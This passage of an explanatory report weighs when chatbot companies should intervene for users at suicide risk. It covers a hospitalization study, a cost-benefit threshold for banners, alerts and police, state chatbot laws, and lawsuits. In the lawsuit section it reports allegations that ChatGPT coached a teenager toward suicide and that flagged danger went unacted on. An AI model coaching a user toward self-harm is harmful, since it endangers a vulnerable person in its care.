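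For each patient, the researchers calculated how often the evaluating doctor hospitalized other people, compared with colleagues at the same hospital at the same time. They used this tendency to estimate the effect of hospitalization itself. The data cover 16,630 first evaluations of adults under 65 by 424 doctors at 14 hospitals from June 2014 through 2023. Doctors ordered hospitalization in 78% of these evaluations, initially for up to five days.

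This method measures the effect only on "judgment call" patients, whom some doctors would admit and others would release. They made up about 43% of the sample.

| Within three months of the evaluation | If released | If hospitalized |
|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide or overdose | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Charge for a violent crime | 3.3% | 5.9% |

Hospitalization therefore led to about one extra death for every 100 judgment-call patients. The researchers call the result surprising in their *FAQ about Involuntary Hospitalization*. The extra deaths may be partly due to the way a hospital stay disrupts a patient's life. Earnings fell by an average of $1,128 in the following quarter, or 19% of what employed patients had earned in the quarter before. Among people who had not stayed in a homeless shelter during the previous year, shelter use rose by 1.5 percentage points in the first month. Hospitalized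 patients did not use more outpatient care afterward, so the stay did not seem to connect them with longer-term help.

The result does not show that hospitalization harms everyone. It can't measure the effect on people whom every doctor would admit, and they may benefit. Allegheny County also hospitalizes an unusually high share of the people it evaluates, so its borderline patients may be in less danger than those elsewhere. The deaths also include accidental overdoses, so the finding is less specific to suicide.

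#### How far the result applies to milder steps

The harms that Emanuel and colleagues could trace, such as missing a week of work or losing a shelter bed, don't apply directly to most of what a chatbot company might do. Sending a text message to a friend, for example, doesn't cause either of them.

The study did test one milder step, sending someone for evaluation. Relatives who want this have to call a county hotline, where a staff member decides whether to approve the request. Among the staff who handled the most calls, approval rates ranged from 73% to 95%, and this variation let the researchers estimate the effect of being sent for evaluation. They found no significant effect on deaths or violent charges, but the estimates were very imprecise and leaned toward harm, so they are not good evidence that the step is safe.

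Alerting a friend or relative can also lead to involuntary hospitalization. Friends and relatives made almost half of the referrals in the study, and police take people to the hospital once staff approve a request. Staff approved 84% of calls overall. If ChatGPT alerted a frightened father in Pittsburgh and he called the hotline, the chance that his child would be hospitalized involuntarily would be roughly 0.84 × 0.78, or about two in three, at the study's average rates. A company that sends an alert should therefore suggest gentler options, such as a visit or a call to 988, and say in what order to try them.

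### How sure a company should be before it acts

How much certainty a company needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability that the person is at risk, *B* the benefit of intervening if they are, and *C* the cost of intervening if they are not. The expected benefit of acting is *p* × *B*, and the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*. The benefit is larger when:

*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

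Only the ratio of *C* to *B* matters, so the company has to decide how many mistaken interventions one correct intervention is worth, but it doesn't have to put a price on a life. The values below are illustrative, and people will reasonably dispute them.

| Step | Assumed cost of a mistake | Act when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Banner | One thousandth of the benefit | 0.1% |
| Alert to another person | One tenth of the benefit | 9.1% |
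| Police visit | Half of the benefit | 33% |

In the earlier example, the detector had a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.98, and about 6.5% of the users it flagged were at risk. That is 65 times the threshold for showing a banner but too low to justify an alert.

Among a million users, the detector would flag 1,380 people who were at risk and 19,970 who weren't. If a correct alert does ten times as much good as a mistaken one does harm, the alerts would do more harm than good, because the correct ones would offset only 13,800 of the 19,970 mistaken ones. If a correct banner does 1,000 times as much good as a mistaken one does harm, the good would outweigh the harm by about 69 to 1.

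If human reviewers rejected half of the false alarms and wrongly rejected a tenth of the real cases, about 11% of the remaining people would be at risk, which is enough for an alert. The reviewers wouldn't have to be very good, because the detector has already removed most users. The 6.5% is also an average across all flagged users. Some will have said they plan to die tonight, while others only sound gloomy, and a company could send alerts for the first group alone.

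#### Where the numbers are open to dispute

Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the answer. If the harm of a mistaken alert is one twentieth of the benefit of a correct one, the threshold falls to 4.8%, and the detector's results could justify alerts without review. If the harm is one fifth of the benefit, the threshold rises to 16.7%, and even the reviewed cases would fall below it.

About 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is above the banner's 0.1% threshold, so under the rule, OpenAI would show the banner to everyone. Perhaps OpenAI should make crisis resources easy for everyone to find. But people soon ignore a banner that is always there, which lowers *B* and raises the threshold.

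*B* also depends on whether the step works. Suppose the alert's threshold of 9.1% is based on every contact responding in time. If only half do, the benefit halves and the threshold rises to 16.7%. A slow or unreliable alert therefore needs stronger evidence than a fast one, even though it looks less drastic.

If an intervention harms people who really are at risk, *B* is negative, and even certainty that someone is at risk cannot justify it. Emanuel's results suggest that hospitalization may have been harmful in this way for judgment-call patients. A company considering calling the police should therefore know what usually happens to people after the police arrive, as well as how accurate its detector is.

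The rule also doesn't count users who hide their distress because they have heard about alerts, and nobody has measured how many there are. It adds up benefits and harms regardless of who is affected, although the person who suffers from a false alarm gets nothing in return. The same step harms some users, such as a teenager with a violent parent, far more than others.

Someone who puts a high value on self-determination could reject the calculation for adults with capacity, however high *p* is, but still accept it for people who can't weigh the choice at that moment. A sensible policy would use the threshold as a minimum, then require the provider to consider whether the person has refused that particular step and seems able to understand the refusal.

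### What the law requires

US states have passed a series of laws on companion chatbots. Some clauses require the company to act when a user is in danger, while others require it to remind users of something, usually that the chatbot isn't human.

| Law | In force from | Action in a crisis | Regular reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | November 2025 | Refer users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm to crisis services | AI reminder every three hours for all users |
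| California SB 243 | January 2026 | Keep a protocol against suicide and self-harm content, and refer users to crisis services | AI and break reminders every three hours for known minors |
| Oregon SB 1546 | January 2027 | Detect suicidal thoughts and interrupt with a referral | AI reminder every three hours for minors |
| Washington HB 2225 | January 2027 | Refer users to crisis services, including for self-harm related to eating disorders | AI reminder every three hours for adults and every hour for minors |

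MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states with AI companion chatbot laws by the middle of 2026. All twelve require a crisis protocol and reminders that the chatbot is an AI. The laws in Connecticut and Rhode Island also cover threats to other people. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) adds a Tennessee law, in force since July, that bars AI systems from posing as licensed mental health professionals. That law might have affected a persona like Harry.

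The crisis clauses are more useful than those requiring a chatbot to disclose that it isn't human, which most users already know. But even the crisis clauses mostly require just a notice. SB 243, as reproduced in LegiScan's *CA SB243*, forbids a company to offer a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include a notice that refers users to a hotline or text line if they express suicidal thoughts, but the user still has to make contact. The duty to refer depends on what the user "expresses," so it is unclear how it applies to someone who only hints.

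People injured because a company violated SB 243 can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, according to *SB 1119* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill. Companies must also publish their protocols and, from July 2027, report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The office will post data from these reports, which could provide some of the figures that companies have so far not disclosed.

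Anthropic publishes a protocol of this kind for Claude. It describes the automated detection that triggers a banner, and separate internal procedures for concerns that arrive in other ways, such as a report from another person. Under those procedures, staff assess how specific and imminent the danger is. The protocol doesn't list what they can do next, so a worried relative who writes to Anthropic can't tell from it whether anyone would contact the user.

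These laws may not cover every chatbot that people confide in. California's definition includes systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, which could describe many general-purpose chatbots. But most of the state laws exempt products whose main purpose isn't companionship, such as productivity tools and virtual assistants. Rottenberg mostly used ChatGPT for recipes and cover letters. Whether a law like New York's would have protected her might have depended on how a court classified ChatGPT.

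#### California's duty to alert parents

California has now gone further for children with SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, 2026 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, the company has to alert the child's parents and could face legal liability if it fails to act. The law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. It also limits how long minors can use chatbots, and OpenAI supported it.

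Requiring an alert for children but not for adults fits the ethical distinction, because parents already make many decisions for their children. The requirement also keeps the company from deciding that an alert isn't worth the trouble.

The committee's analysis describes the bill as it stood in June, and the signed version may differ. The duty to notify covered only children whose accounts were linked to a parent's, so a teenager with an unlinked account would not have had this protection. The company would have had up to 12 hours to notify the parent, which is far too long for a crisis that lasts minutes. It would also have had to tell children with linked accounts that a parent might be notified. This is fairer than a secret alert, but it could lead some children to avoid typing anything that would trigger one.

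Another part of the June version could have made detection harder. Unless a parent agreed, a child's chatbot would have deleted conversations within 48 hours and not used them in later ones. This would have protected children's privacy but ruled out anything like OpenAI's safety summaries for most children. The June version also capped each conversation at one hour and total use at two hours a day. The committee's summary mentions no exception for a child who reaches the cap during a crisis.

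Public prosecutors could have sought up to $5,000 per child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Children who suffered actual harm, or their parents, could also have sued. The main duties were due to begin by July 1, 2027.

Congress has not set a common standard, so a user's legal protection still depends largely on where they live. MultiState described comprehensive federal AI legislation as stalled in mid-2026.

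### Raine v. OpenAI and related lawsuits

One issue in the lawsuits is whether a company that detects danger must do more than recommend help. Adam Raine's family sued OpenAI in California in 2025, after he died at 16. They allege that OpenAI's systems flagged messages he sent about self-harm, and that the company neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone. They also allege that ChatGPT coached him.

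OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused a teenager's death by suicide. In a court filing, the company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It also said he had told ChatGPT that he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he first used it.

OpenAI cites the 100 referrals as evidence that its product did what it should. They can also be read as evidence that it didn't, because a suggestion that someone has not acted on dozens of times will probably not work the next time. If the family's claims and OpenAI's count are both accurate, the company's software detected the danger, but a 16-year-old in crisis still had to decide what to do.

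If a ruling punished companies only for ignoring their own flags, a company that never looked for danger could face less liability, because it would have no flags to show that it had been warned. Laws that require detection, such as Oregon's, make it harder to avoid liability this way.

Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that at the end of January a San Francisco judge ordered 13 lawsuits against OpenAI and Sam Altman to be coordinated. Coordination lets one judge handle shared evidence and legal questions, but it does not decide who is right. A court order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists Raine's case and others, including one brought by Allan Brooks, the Toronto recruiter whose question about pi led to a long delusion.

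As the name of the coordinated proceeding suggests, product liability is one of the plaintiffs' main legal theories. They can argue that ChatGPT was defective or lacked adequate warnings without first proving that OpenAI owed its users the same duty of care that a therapist owes patients.

In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a related wrongful death suit over ChatGPT's alleged role in two deaths, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He found that the state cases would not resolve all of its claims.

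The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) reports another suit, filed by a Canadian mother in a US court in June. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. These are also allegations, and the number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how often chatbots cause harm.

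Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's defense in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack. Therapists can have such a duty under *Tarasoff*, a 1976 case in which the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone else must take reasonable steps to protect that person. A therapist knows the patient and can ask more questions, which makes it hard to extend the rule to a company with hundreds of millions of users. The comparison is stronger once trained staff have read a conversation and judged the danger real.

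Reading more conversations also carries legal risk. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports a proposed class action by two ChatGPT users, who allege that people at outside companies read millions of conversations without users' consent. The complaint is about privacy in general, but a company that hired thousands of reviewers to catch crises would have to tell its users who the reviewers are and what they can see.
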